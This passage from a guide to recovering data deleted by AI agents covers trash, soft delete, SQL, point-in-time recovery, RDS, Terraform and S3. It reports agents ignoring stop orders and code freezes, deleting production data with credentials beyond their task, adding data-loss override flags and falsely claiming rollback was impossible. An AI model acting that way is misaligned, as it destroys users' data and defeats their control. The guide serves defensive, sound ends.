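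Personal OneDrive accounts may behave differently. In Pernot (2024), *OneDrive Permanently Delete Item*, a respondent from Microsoft said that `permanentDelete` worked only on business accounts and SharePoint, and that the reference page listed personal accounts by mistake. Microsoft's page still lists a permission for personal accounts, so either the call now works there or the error has not been corrected.

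Microsoft's *driveItem* listed Graph's restore call as available only for personal OneDrive. An agent on a work account could therefore put a file in the recycle bin but not restore it with that call. The user would have to restore it in the browser.

### Five letters among 500 newsletters

Suppose a user asks an agent on 1 June to clear out old newsletters. The agent searches for messages over a year old that contain the word "unsubscribe", and finds 500. Five are from a friend who sends letters through a mailing service, and the user wants to keep them. The agent can delete the 500 messages in four ways.

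| Call path | Where the letters go | If the user misses them on 11 June | If the user misses them on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail `batchModify`, adding the trash label | The trash | The user moves them back | A Workspace administrator can restore them until about 26 July, but a private user has lost them |
| Gmail `batchDelete` | Nowhere the user can look | A Workspace administrator can restore them until about 26 June, but a private user has lost them | They are gone, unless Vault kept them |
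| Graph delete | Deleted Items or Deletions | The user restores them in Outlook | They may still be in Deleted Items, if they went there and nothing has cleared it |
| Graph `permanentDelete` | Purges | An administrator can search for them, if they are still there | They are gone, unless a hold kept them |

The Outlook rows are based on the default 14-day retention period. With Indiana's seven-day period, letters that went to Deletions would have expired on 8 June, before the user noticed they were missing. With Delaware's settings, letters that went to Deleted Items would be recoverable until about 15 July.

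A Workspace administrator has to restore mail by date range, as with Drive files, so the 495 newsletters come back with the five letters. An Exchange administrator can search the Purges folder for the friend's address and recover only the five letters. Selected messages can therefore be easier to recover after a permanent deletion in Exchange than in Workspace, although there is less time to do it.

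Gmail's usage limits give programs a slight incentive to delete messages permanently instead of trashing them. By Muhammad's figures, trashing a single message uses 20 units, permanently deleting one uses 10, and each user has 6,000 units a minute. An agent trashing 500 messages one by one hits the limit after 300 and has to wait, but it can permanently delete all 500 within the minute. If an agent hits the limit and looks for a faster call, it will find both `batchModify` and `batchDelete` at 50 units, but only `batchModify` lets the user recover the messages.

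Asking for approval is only a partial safeguard. In Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails*, an example of how to use Claude, the model sorts 847 messages by sender, leaves alone anything from a person or with an attachment, and asks before deleting. This procedure is sensible, but the friend's letters come from a mailing service's address, so they could easily be grouped with automated mail. A user who approves a summary of several hundred messages may not notice the five letters among them.

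### Finding out which call a tool makes

Most agents reach a mailbox through a ready-made tool, and the tool's command may behave differently from the API call of the same name. Nylas's `email delete` moves a message to the trash. A mail-cleaning add-on that ClawKit lists for the agent OpenClaw also moves messages to the trash, unless the agent adds `--delete`, which deletes them permanently.

In `gog`, a tool that gives agents a command line for Google accounts, "delete" can mean either moving something to the trash or removing it permanently. In the version published on 15 January (gogcli, 2026), `gog drive delete` moves a file to the trash. But `gog gmail batch delete` deletes messages permanently, as the project's later instructions make clear.

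The user can answer most of these questions by sending themselves two messages with an unusual word in the subject line, having the agent delete them with its usual tool, and then looking for them. In Gmail they should be in the trash. In Outlook they should be in Deleted Items or in the list that "Recover Deleted Items" opens. If they are in neither place, the tool is probably using `permanentDelete`. As with the dummy files, the agent may use a different call next time even if these messages are recoverable.

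### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known mailbox incident involves `gog`. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her email. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room, and her instruction was lost.

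Yue's screenshots show that at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. she told the agent to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Later accounts disagree about how much email Yue lost. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent only as trying to delete emails. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent admitted when Yue confronted it that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails without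 approval.

That wording suggests the mail was recoverable. In a note alongside one of its commands, the agent also wrote that it would "trash EVERYTHING" in the inbox older than 15 February, apart from a list of messages to keep. But the note had no effect on what the command did, and an agent's description of its own actions is weak evidence.

It is also unclear whether the January version of `gog` moved deleted messages to the trash or deleted them permanently. By default, it asked for Gmail's full-mailbox scope, which allows permanent deletion. Its instructions listed `batch delete` but no trash command, although an agent could move a message to the trash by changing its labels. The project has since added `gog gmail trash`, which it recommends, and now requires the user to grant an extra scope for permanent deletion.

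The messages probably went to the trash, but the published evidence doesn't prove it. If they did, Yue had until late March to move them back. The messages that the agent archived stayed in her account.

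## Checking what happens to deleted database records

A database stores information in tables, with one row for each customer, order or invoice. People usually see those rows through an application, while an agent often works on the tables directly in SQL, the language most databases use. SQL has no trash, so many applications imitate one by adding a column, often called `deleted_at`, to each table. When someone clicks the delete button, the application records the current time in that column and hides the row from every screen.

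Suppose a shop's application has this `customers` table:

| id | name | deleted_at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Brandt | |
| 2 | Ben Okafor | |
| 3 | Chloe Lim | |

When an employee clicks Delete next to Ben Okafor, the application marks his row:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 2;
```

He disappears from the customer list because the list asks only for unmarked rows:

```sql
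SELECT id, name FROM customers WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;
```

An agent that has to remove the same customer may well use SQL's own command for the purpose:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 2;
```

After the button, the table still has three rows:

| id | name | deleted_at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Brandt | |
| 2 | Ben Okafor | 2026-06-01 10:15 |
| 3 | Chloe Lim | |

After the agent's command, it has two:

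| id | name | deleted_at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Brandt | |
| 3 | Chloe Lim | |

The two results look the same on screen, but an administrator can undo the button's deletion by clearing the `deleted_at` date in Ben's row. The `DELETE` command removed the whole row, so it can't be undone this way. In the database, `deleted_at` is an ordinary date column with no connection to the `DELETE` command.

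Soft delete can also mislead an agent that hasn't been asked to delete anything. If the agent's query leaves out the `deleted_at` condition, the results include deleted customers, and the agent may email them. If the table allows each email address only once, a deleted customer who tries to sign up again gets an error, because the old row still holds their address. An agent told to fix the error may simply delete that row.

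You can find out whether an application has this kind of trash by creating a dummy customer, deleting it with the button, and looking for its row in the table with SQL. If the row is still there, comparing it with a live row shows which column marks the deletion. If the row is gone, the button itself performs a hard delete.

### What DELETE, TRUNCATE and DROP remove

SQL has three main commands for removing data. The table, based on PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* and *DROP TABLE* documentation, shows how these commands work in PostgreSQL, a free database that many web applications use.

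| Command | What it removes | Effect on tables that refer to this one |
|---|---|---|
| `DELETE` with a `WHERE` condition | The rows that match | Depends on the rule attached to the link |
| `DELETE` without `WHERE` | Every row | Depends on the rule attached to the link |
| `TRUNCATE` | Every row, much faster | The command fails if such tables exist |
| `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` | Every row | Empties them too |
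| `DROP TABLE` | The table itself, with its indexes and triggers | The command fails if such tables exist |
| `DROP TABLE ... CASCADE` | The table itself, with its indexes and triggers | They keep their rows but lose the link |

`CASCADE` is much more destructive after `TRUNCATE` than after `DROP TABLE`. `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` also empties `orders`, if `orders` refers to `customers`, and then any table that refers to `orders`.

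A plain `DELETE` can also cascade, even if the command doesn't include the word `CASCADE`. Neon's *PostgreSQL DELETE CASCADE* explains that whoever designs the tables can add the rule `ON DELETE CASCADE` to the link between them. If Ben has 12 orders and the link has this rule, deleting Ben deletes all 12. PostgreSQL still returns `DELETE 1`, because it counts only the rows deleted from the table named in the command. The application's button doesn't delete the orders, because marking a row as deleted doesn't trigger the cascade. If the link has no such rule, PostgreSQL by default blocks the deletion of a customer who has orders, and an agent may respond by deleting the orders first.

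This query lists every link in a PostgreSQL database that cascades, and it changes nothing:

```sql
SELECT confrelid::regclass AS delete_here,
       conrelid::regclass AS also_deletes_here
FROM pg_constraint
WHERE contype = 'f' AND confdeltype = 'c';
```

Some developers build a safer trash with a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a command changes a table. A trigger can copy each row to an archive table before `DELETE` removes it, whoever sent the command. But `TRUNCATE` doesn't set off delete triggers, so no rows are copied to the archive when an agent empties the table that way.

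### What a transaction can still undo

A transaction groups several commands so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until the transaction ends, the database can put everything back:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE name LIKE 'B%';
ROLLBACK;
```

`ROLLBACK` restores every row that the `DELETE` removed, including rows in linked tables. If the agent expected to delete one customer and the reply is `DELETE 412`, it can still roll back. Once `COMMIT` ends the transaction, PostgreSQL has no command that reverses the deletion.

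Most database tools commit each command as soon as it finishes, unless someone has typed `BEGIN` first. So an agent that sends a single `DELETE` usually can't undo it by the time it reads the reply.

In PostgreSQL, `ROLLBACK` also reverses `TRUNCATE` and `DROP TABLE`. However, *TRUNCATE*, on the reference site dbsyntax, lists the command as committing automatically in MySQL and Oracle. Yugabyte's database accepts PostgreSQL's commands, but Yugabyte's *TRUNCATE* warns that the command isn't transactional there. An agent that runs `BEGIN` before `TRUNCATE` as a precaution may therefore still be unable to roll it back.

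### Recovering a database to a chosen moment

Once a deletion is final, the best remedy is usually point-in-time recovery, which rebuilds the database as it was at a moment just before the loss. PostgreSQL records every change to its data in a log, mainly so that it can repair itself after a crash. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to use the same log for recovery:

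1. Before any loss, an administrator makes a base backup, which is a copy of all the database's files.
2. From then on, the server copies each log file to separate storage when the file is full.
3. After a loss, the administrator loads the base backup, and the server repeats the logged changes in order until it reaches the chosen moment.

The moment chosen for recovery must come before the deletion, because the log also contains the deletion and replaying it to the end would remove the data again. A standby server that continuously copies the main one does not protect against deletion either, because it repeats the deletion within moments, as a synced folder does.

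Suppose the base backup dates from Sunday night, an agent drops the `orders` table on Wednesday at 14:07, and someone notices at 16:30. If the administrator restores the database to 14:06, the orders come back, but everything entered in the following 2 hours and 24 minutes is missing. That includes changes to tables the agent never touched, because PostgreSQL can restore only the whole cluster, meaning all the databases that one server runs. The administrator can avoid this loss by restoring to a second server and copying only the missing table back to the live one.

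None of this works unless the administrator has already set `wal_level` to `replica` or higher, turned on `archive_mode`, and supplied a command or program that copies the log files. Changing `wal_level` requires a restart. Without archiving, the server normally keeps only a few log files and reuses them. An export made with `pg_dump`, a common backup tool, can restore the data as it was at the time of the export, but the server can't replay the log on top of it.

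Log files are normally 16 MB each, so a quiet database may take hours to fill one, and its latest changes aren't copied until then. The PostgreSQL documentation recommends forcing a new file every minute or so. The delay matters most when the server is gone, for example because an agent deleted it along with its snapshots.

On a server that a company runs itself, these two commands show whether archiving is on and when it last succeeded or failed:

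```sql
SHOW archive_mode;
SELECT last_archived_time, last_failed_time FROM pg_stat_archiver;
```

Companies that host databases often set up point-in-time recovery by their own methods, so the provider's settings page is the place to check how many days back a restore can go.

### Salesforce's Recycle Bin

Salesforce, which companies use to keep records of customers and sales, has a trash that works for programs as well as people. According to Salesforce's *Deleting Records*, records that a program deletes go to the Recycle Bin for 15 days. Salesforce's *delete()*, the reference page for its ordinary delete call, compares the call to SQL's `DELETE`, which is misleading about whether the records can be recovered.

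Salesforce's soft delete works like `deleted_at`. According to Salesforce's *Perform Data Deletes and Extracts*, the service flags the record as deleted and leaves it in the database. Because the service sets the flag, an agent can't bypass it just by not knowing about it.

An agent can bypass it by choosing another operation, however. Salesforce's Bulk API, which handles large numbers of records, offers both `delete` and `hardDelete`.

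| Operation | Where the records go | Time to restore them | What the caller needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete()`, or `delete` in the Bulk API | The Recycle Bin | Up to 15 days | The right to delete those records |
| `hardDelete` in the Bulk API | They skip the Recycle Bin | None | A permission that is off by default, and a Salesforce user licence |
| `emptyRecycleBin()` | They leave the Recycle Bin | None | Access to the records in the bin |

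An administrator must enable the permission for `hardDelete`, according to Salesforce's *Create a Job*. Companies have a reason to enable it, because Salesforce's training material recommends hard deletion for large volumes to keep the system fast. The permission also lets people hard delete through Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for moving records in bulk, according to *Data Loader Behavior with Bulk API Enabled*.

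Leaving the permission off doesn't prevent permanent deletion. An agent can delete records normally and then call `emptyRecycleBin()`, which purges up to 200 records at a time. Salesforce's *emptyRecycleBin()* lets users purge records from their own bin and their subordinates' bins, and users with the "Modify All Data" permission can purge records from anyone's. Programs can usually still read purged records with `queryAll()` for about 24 hours, so someone who acts within that time may be able to copy their contents into new records.

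As in SharePoint, deleted records are removed early if the bin fills up. Salesforce's bin holds 5,000 records per user licence, and when it is full, Salesforce removes the oldest records that have been there for at least two hours. If an agent at a company with five licences uses the ordinary delete on 40,000 old sales leads, the bin has room for only 25,000, so at least 15,000 records have to be removed. A record that a colleague deleted by accident last week would be among the first removed, and many of the agent's own deletions may be restorable for only two hours.

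Salesforce's delete call cascades too, so deleting a company's account also deletes its contacts. According to Salesforce's *undelete()*, restoring the account also restores the contacts. Some records can't be restored, such as those listing which employees work on an account. Programs can check a field called `undeletable`, which is true when a record can be restored.

### The Replit loss at SaaStr

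Replit is an online service that hosts applications and provides an AI agent to write them. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent in writing to change nothing.

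The agent may not have written a `DELETE` statement. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent named the command as `npm run db:push`, which in such projects typically makes the database's structure match the application's code. The headline exaggerates the work at stake, since SaaStr describes nine days of building. The agent could reach live data because Replit then gave each application a single database for both testing and real use, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

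SaaStr got its data back, although the agent had wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, which may mean that he started the rollback himself. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't say how many records were restored.

A Replit rollback is different from the SQL command of the same name. Replit's agent saves checkpoints as it works, and a user can return the project to any of them, even long after a deletion has become final. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback covered. The documentation described the feature as affecting the development environment, and the rollback probably restored SaaStr's live data because live and test data shared one database.

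Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, SFist (2025) reported. Replit began giving applications separate development and production databases, first in beta according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It also improved rollback, gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation, and announced a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze.

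Replit's *Production databases* now states that the agent can read production data but can't modify it. A deletion can still reach production indirectly. If the agent removes a column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to production when the user next publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for approval, so it matters that the user reviews them carefully. Renaming a column is especially risky because Replit drops the old column's data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

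The separation also means that a checkpoint rollback no longer changes production data, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Users instead restore production with point-in-time recovery, which is on by default with a seven-day window. They can shorten the window to six hours or turn recovery off, and the more expensive plans allow 28 days. A restore replaces the live data and can't be followed by a restore to a later moment, so a user who mistakenly restores to Monday when Wednesday would have worked loses two days of entries. Before restoring, users can view the tables as they stood at a given time.

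### Migration commands and the 87 tables

Developers usually describe the tables they want in a file called a schema, and a tool generates the SQL commands, called a migration, that make the database match it. Some tools also have a shortcut, meant for test databases, that makes the database match the schema immediately. If an agent runs the shortcut on a live database with an `invoices` table that isn't in the schema, the shortcut may drop the table. The agent never types `DELETE` or `DROP`, so a safeguard that searches its commands for those words won't detect the deletion.

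Madden (2026) reports in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables. The database address in the project's `.env` file pointed to production, and the tool didn't check it. Madden blames the tools' messages. When a tool refuses to destroy data, its error message often names the option that overrides the refusal, such as `--accept-data-loss`, and an agent trying to finish its task adds it.

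The evidence for this case is thin. Madden's source for the figure of 87 is one user's report on Claude Code's public issue tracker, and the article doesn't identify the exact command or say whether the user recovered the data. Madden also works for Prisma, which makes a migration tool, and tells the story to introduce a new version meant to prevent such accidents. The mechanism is easier to believe, since the override options exist and Madden admits that older versions of Prisma suggested wiping the database when they ran into problems.

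According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer gave a Claude Opus 5 agent access to a personal project's live database while it repaired the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Older versions of Prisma do some of this work in a shadow database, which they wipe at the start of each run without confirmation. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

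A command called "diff" sounds read-only. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a similar misunderstanding, in which an agent picked up production credentials from a stray `.env` file and wiped the database with a command listed as read-only in its own notes.

Prisma now blocks its reset command when it detects that an agent is running it. The agent must ask the user for consent. According to Prisma's documentation, it then sets a variable recording that consent and runs the command again. Because the agent sets the variable itself, the block only works if the agent actually asks. Prisma 8 removes the reset command and the shadow database, but Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the production password from connecting directly to the database.

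Before an agent runs any migration, the user can open the project's `.env` file and compare the database address in it with the production address on the provider's website. This check takes a minute and would have exposed the problem in both the 87-table case and Wisp's.

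## Checking whether backups survive when a server or storage volume is deleted

Point-in-time recovery works only if the backup and the log outlive the database. On a cloud service they often don't, because a cascading delete removes automatic backups along with the server or storage volume (a virtual disk) that they protect. This is sensible, since few customers want to keep paying for backups of servers they have deleted. But an agent can delete a whole server with one command, and the backups that could have restored a dropped table may be deleted with it.

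### What survives the deletion of an RDS database

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs databases for its customers through a service called RDS, in which each database server is called an instance. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, deleting an instance also deletes some of its backups but not others.

| Copy | How it comes about | When someone deletes the instance | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
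| Automated backups | RDS takes regular snapshots and saves a log of changes | RDS deletes them, unless the caller chooses to retain them | If retained, 35 days at most |
| Automated backups copied to another region | RDS repeats them in a second location that the customer chose | They stay | Until their retention period ends |
| Manual snapshot | A person or program requests it | It stays | Until someone deletes it |
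| Final snapshot | RDS takes it just before the deletion, unless the caller skips it | It stays | Until someone deletes it |

Automated backups are the most useful of these for undoing a mistake, because they allow a restore to a chosen moment, but they are also the easiest to lose. Customers could not keep them after deleting a database until November 2018, when AWS announced the option in *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018), and a caller still has to request it.

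According to *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's reference page for the API call, RDS by default removes a deleted instance's automated backups immediately but takes a final snapshot. The caller must name that snapshot, so a request that contains only the instance's name fails. An agent can fix the error by supplying a name or by setting `SkipFinalSnapshot` to true, as AWS's sample request does. If the instance has broken down and has the status `failed`, RDS will delete it only without a final snapshot, so an agent that deletes a broken database to rebuild it can't keep a final snapshot of it.

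Suppose a shop's instance, `shop-db`, keeps automated backups for seven days, and someone took a manual snapshot on 24 May. An agent deletes the instance on 1 June at 15:00.

| Options in the delete command | Newest data the owner can restore | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| `--skip-final-snapshot --delete-automated-backups` | The data of 24 May | No time limit |
| `--skip-final-snapshot --no-delete-automated-backups` | The data from shortly before the deletion, or from a chosen moment in the previous week | About 8 June |
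| `--final-db-snapshot-identifier shop-db-last` | The data at the deletion | No time limit |

The first command loses eight days of the shop's orders. The last one takes a final snapshot but removes the automated backups by default. If the agent had emptied the `orders` table at 14:00, the final snapshot would hold an empty table, and the owner could not restore the data from 13:59. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly suggests taking a final snapshot even when retaining the automated backups, because the retained ones expire. Keeping both protects against both kinds of mistake but uses some storage.

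AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether RDS keeps an instance's automated backups by default after the instance is deleted. According to a help page, RDS keeps them for their normal retention period, but according to the API reference, it deletes them. The reference is the better guide for an agent that uses the API, since it describes the call itself. CloudFormation, AWS's tool for creating servers and databases from a written template, also deletes automated snapshots. AWS warns that this happens even when CloudFormation replaces an instance during an update, so an agent that edits a template can lose the backups without intending to delete anything.

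These two commands show what protection the databases in one region have, and they change nothing:

```
aws rds describe-db-instances --output table \
  --query "DBInstances[*].[DBInstanceIdentifier,BackupRetentionPeriod,DeletionProtection]"

aws rds describe-db-snapshots --snapshot-type manual --output table \
  --query "DBSnapshots[*].[DBInstanceIdentifier,SnapshotCreateTime]"
```

A zero in the first list means the database has no automated backups. The newest date beside a database in the second list is the latest point its owner could restore it to after the most destructive form of the delete command. If a database isn't in the second list, that command leaves the owner no restorable copy in the region.

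### How Terraform decides what to delete

Many companies manage their cloud accounts with Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp. Developers write configuration files describing the servers, networks and databases they want, and Terraform creates them. It records what it created in a state file, which links each entry in the configuration to a real object in the account.

Terraform has three main commands. According to HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform*, `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the real objects that Terraform manages from the current folder. `terraform apply` then makes the changes. According to HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state.

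The command `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in its state file. That file might be empty, or it might list a test server or a company's production systems, so someone who reads only the command can't tell what it will delete.

HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends running `terraform plan -destroy` first to see every object that would be deleted. `terraform destroy` also shows this list and waits for a "yes", unless someone has added `-auto-approve`.

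For an RDS database, four settings in the configuration decide what a deletion leaves behind. OpenFabr's *Resource*, a copy of the documentation for Terraform's AWS add-on, gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `backup_retention_period` | 0 | RDS makes no automated backups |
| `delete_automated_backups` | true | Any automated backups go with the instance |
| `skip_final_snapshot` | false | RDS takes a final snapshot, if the configuration gives it a name |
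| `deletion_protection` | false | Nothing blocks the deletion |

The final snapshot is the only protection that is on by default, and the first example on the page turns it off. A developer or agent that starts from that example gets a database with no automated backups, no final snapshot and no deletion protection. AWS turns on deletion protection by default for databases that people create in the console, its website for managing an account, so those databases may be safer than ones created by a script.

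An engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, proposed that GitLab's deployment tool stop deleting a database's automated backups by default when the database is deleted. In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, the engineer called the default surprising and expected it to hurt people at the worst time, when they thought they had backups.

The problem predates coding agents. Pavan K (2018), in *prevent deletion of my rds instance created by modules*, described how a colleague accidentally applied a Terraform change that deleted and recreated resources, including a production RDS database. The team had used a module, a ready-made package of Terraform configuration, that skipped the final snapshot by default. The team's own files therefore weren't enough to show what a deletion would do. Checking these settings requires looking at the values Terraform actually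 uses, which `terraform state show` prints for a given database.

### The DataTalks.Club loss

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses on data and machine learning have had more than 100,000 students. Its course platform ran on AWS and kept two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in an RDS database. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, used it through Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. By about 11 p.m. the course platform was gone. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is the fullest account.

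Claude had advised creating a separate Terraform project for the new site. Grigorev added the site to the existing project instead so that both sites could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m. Claude ran `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, although he assumed it was in online storage. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and planned to create them all again. Grigorev later said in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had let Claude run commands without asking, so it began applying the plan while he was still taking this in. He stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

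He told Claude to use AWS's command line to find the duplicates and delete only those. In the interview he adds that he told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, including the state file, and moved it to the new one. He pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old.

Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then reported that it couldn't finish the clean-up with the command line and would use `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. With the state file it had replaced, this would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev writes in his article that he didn't stop the command,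 and in the interview he remembers agreeing to it.

The command ran with automatic approval and deleted the database, the private network, the application's servers and the load balancers. Grigorev found out when the course website stopped loading. A preview with `terraform plan -destroy` or Terraform's usual confirmation prompt would have listed the production database by name.

At first he was calm, because RDS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But the console showed no snapshots. The event log listed that night's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry. AWS support later told him that the request had been to delete everything.

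Grigorev hasn't published his configuration, but what happened suggests most of the settings. The nightly backups mean he or a module had raised `backup_retention_period` above its default of zero. `delete_automated_backups` was probably at its default of true. `skip_final_snapshot` was almost certainly true, which isn't the default, because otherwise RDS would have left a final snapshot in the console. Deletion protection must have been off. If this is right, one different setting would have left him a copy he could restore himself within the hour.

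Grigorev had no support plan that covered technical problems, so at around midnight he bought one, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS answered in about 40 minutes and confirmed that it had a snapshot he couldn't see. He then spent 40 to 60 minutes on a call with an engineer, who passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, he rebuilt the rest of the system with Terraform.

AWS made the snapshot visible in his account about 24 hours after the deletion. He created a new database from it and counted 1,943,200 rows in the `courses_answer` table alone. He reports that all the homework was visible. He doesn't say when the snapshot was taken. If it was the 2 a.m. backup, the restored database would lack anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

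AWS says automated backups can't be recovered once their instance is deleted, and customers indeed can't recover them on their own. Elsewhere, AWS tells customers who have deleted an instance by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". The hidden copy was complete in Grigorev's case, but that is only one case, and AWS doesn't promise recovery.

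Grigorev blames himself for relying on the agent and for never having tested a restore. Every night, he now exports a backup to separate storage outside Terraform's control. He also built a routine that restores the nightly backup to a new database, runs a simple query on it, and then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. The restore takes 20 to 30 minutes. Testing a restore is a better check than looking at a list of backups because it proves that the data can be recovered.

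The new copies are in the same AWS account as the database. They would survive another `terraform destroy` because they aren't in the state file, but an agent with an administrator's token for the account could still delete them. Grigorev told Rootly that a team should keep production in a separate account, but that he accepts the risk for a one-person project.

### Deleting files and buckets in S3

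Grigorev exports his backups to S3, AWS's storage service, which keeps files, called objects, in containers called buckets. Whether an object survives a deletion depends mainly on versioning, a bucket setting that keeps a version history and is off by default.

AWS states that an object deleted from an S3 bucket without versioning is gone permanently. In a bucket with versioning, an ordinary delete request adds a delete marker as the object's newest version and keeps the earlier versions. Anyone who then requests the object gets a "404 Not Found" error. To permanently delete an earlier version, the caller has to specify its version ID, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*.

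Suppose a bucket holds an accounts file that someone saved on Monday and again on Friday, and an agent then deletes it:

| Version ID | What it is |
|---|---|
| `m3` | The delete marker, now the newest version |
| `v2` | Friday's file |
| `v1` | Monday's file |

The owner gets the file back by deleting the marker:

```
aws s3api delete-object --bucket shop-files --key accounts.csv --version-id m3
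```

Friday's file then becomes the newest version again. If the same command names `v2` instead of `m3`, it permanently destroys Friday's file. Real version IDs are long strings of random characters, so an agent trying to repair its own mistake could easily make it permanent. A person should read the list of versions first.

AWS deletes a bucket only if it is empty. This requirement doesn't always protect the data, because several commands and settings empty the bucket before deleting it.

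| Action | Bucket without versioning | Bucket with versioning |
|---|---|---|
| `aws s3 rm --recursive` | Destroys every object | Adds a delete marker to every object |
| `aws s3 rb --force` | Destroys every object, then the bucket | Fails, because the old versions remain |
| "Empty" in the AWS console | Destroys every object | Destroys every version of every object |
| `terraform destroy`, with `force_destroy` on | Destroys every object, then the bucket | Destroys every version, then the bucket |

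An agent can do more damage through the S3 console than through the command line, whereas the reverse was true of Railway before April 2026. AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket* explains that the console's "Empty" button permanently removes all versions, while in a bucket with versioning the command-line `rm` only adds delete markers.

If `rb --force` fails on a bucket with versioning, an agent trying to delete the bucket may look for code that deletes the versions. AWS publishes such code for programs that remove buckets completely. According to AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket*, AWS can't restore a deleted bucket. Another customer may be able to take its name and receive requests meant for the old bucket. Terraform's `force_destroy` is off by default, so `terraform destroy` normally stops with an error when a bucket isn't empty.

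An agent can also destroy objects without sending any delete request, by setting a lifecycle rule that makes S3 remove objects when they reach a certain age. AWS recommends such rules for emptying large buckets. A rule that expires current objects one day after creation and then removes old versions will gradually empty a bucket. This can take days, so someone who notices the rule early can still save some of the objects.

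Lifecycle rules also determine how long files remain recoverable after an ordinary deletion. To save money, many companies have a rule that removes old versions after a set period, such as 30 days. If an agent deletes the accounts file on 1 June, Friday's version becomes an old version that day, and the rule destroys it around 1 July. The main exception is Object Lock, which keeps S3 from destroying a version before a set date.

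Running `aws s3api get-bucket-versioning --bucket <bucket-name>` shows whether versioning is on for an S3 bucket. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* advises looking for a missing object by opening the bucket in the console and turning on "Show versions". If neither the object nor a delete marker appears, the object is permanently gone.

### The PocketOS loss

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database on Railway and left the company unable to access the database's backups. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS founder Jer Crane published his account about 30 hours later, before he knew whether the data would be recovered.

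Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the application used for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he did not know that it also allowed volume deletion, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. The agent sent the `volumeDelete` call, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

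When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether production used the same volume. Crane treats this reply as a confession. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, objects that a language model can't report why it did something and only writes a plausible answer.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company was still charging them.

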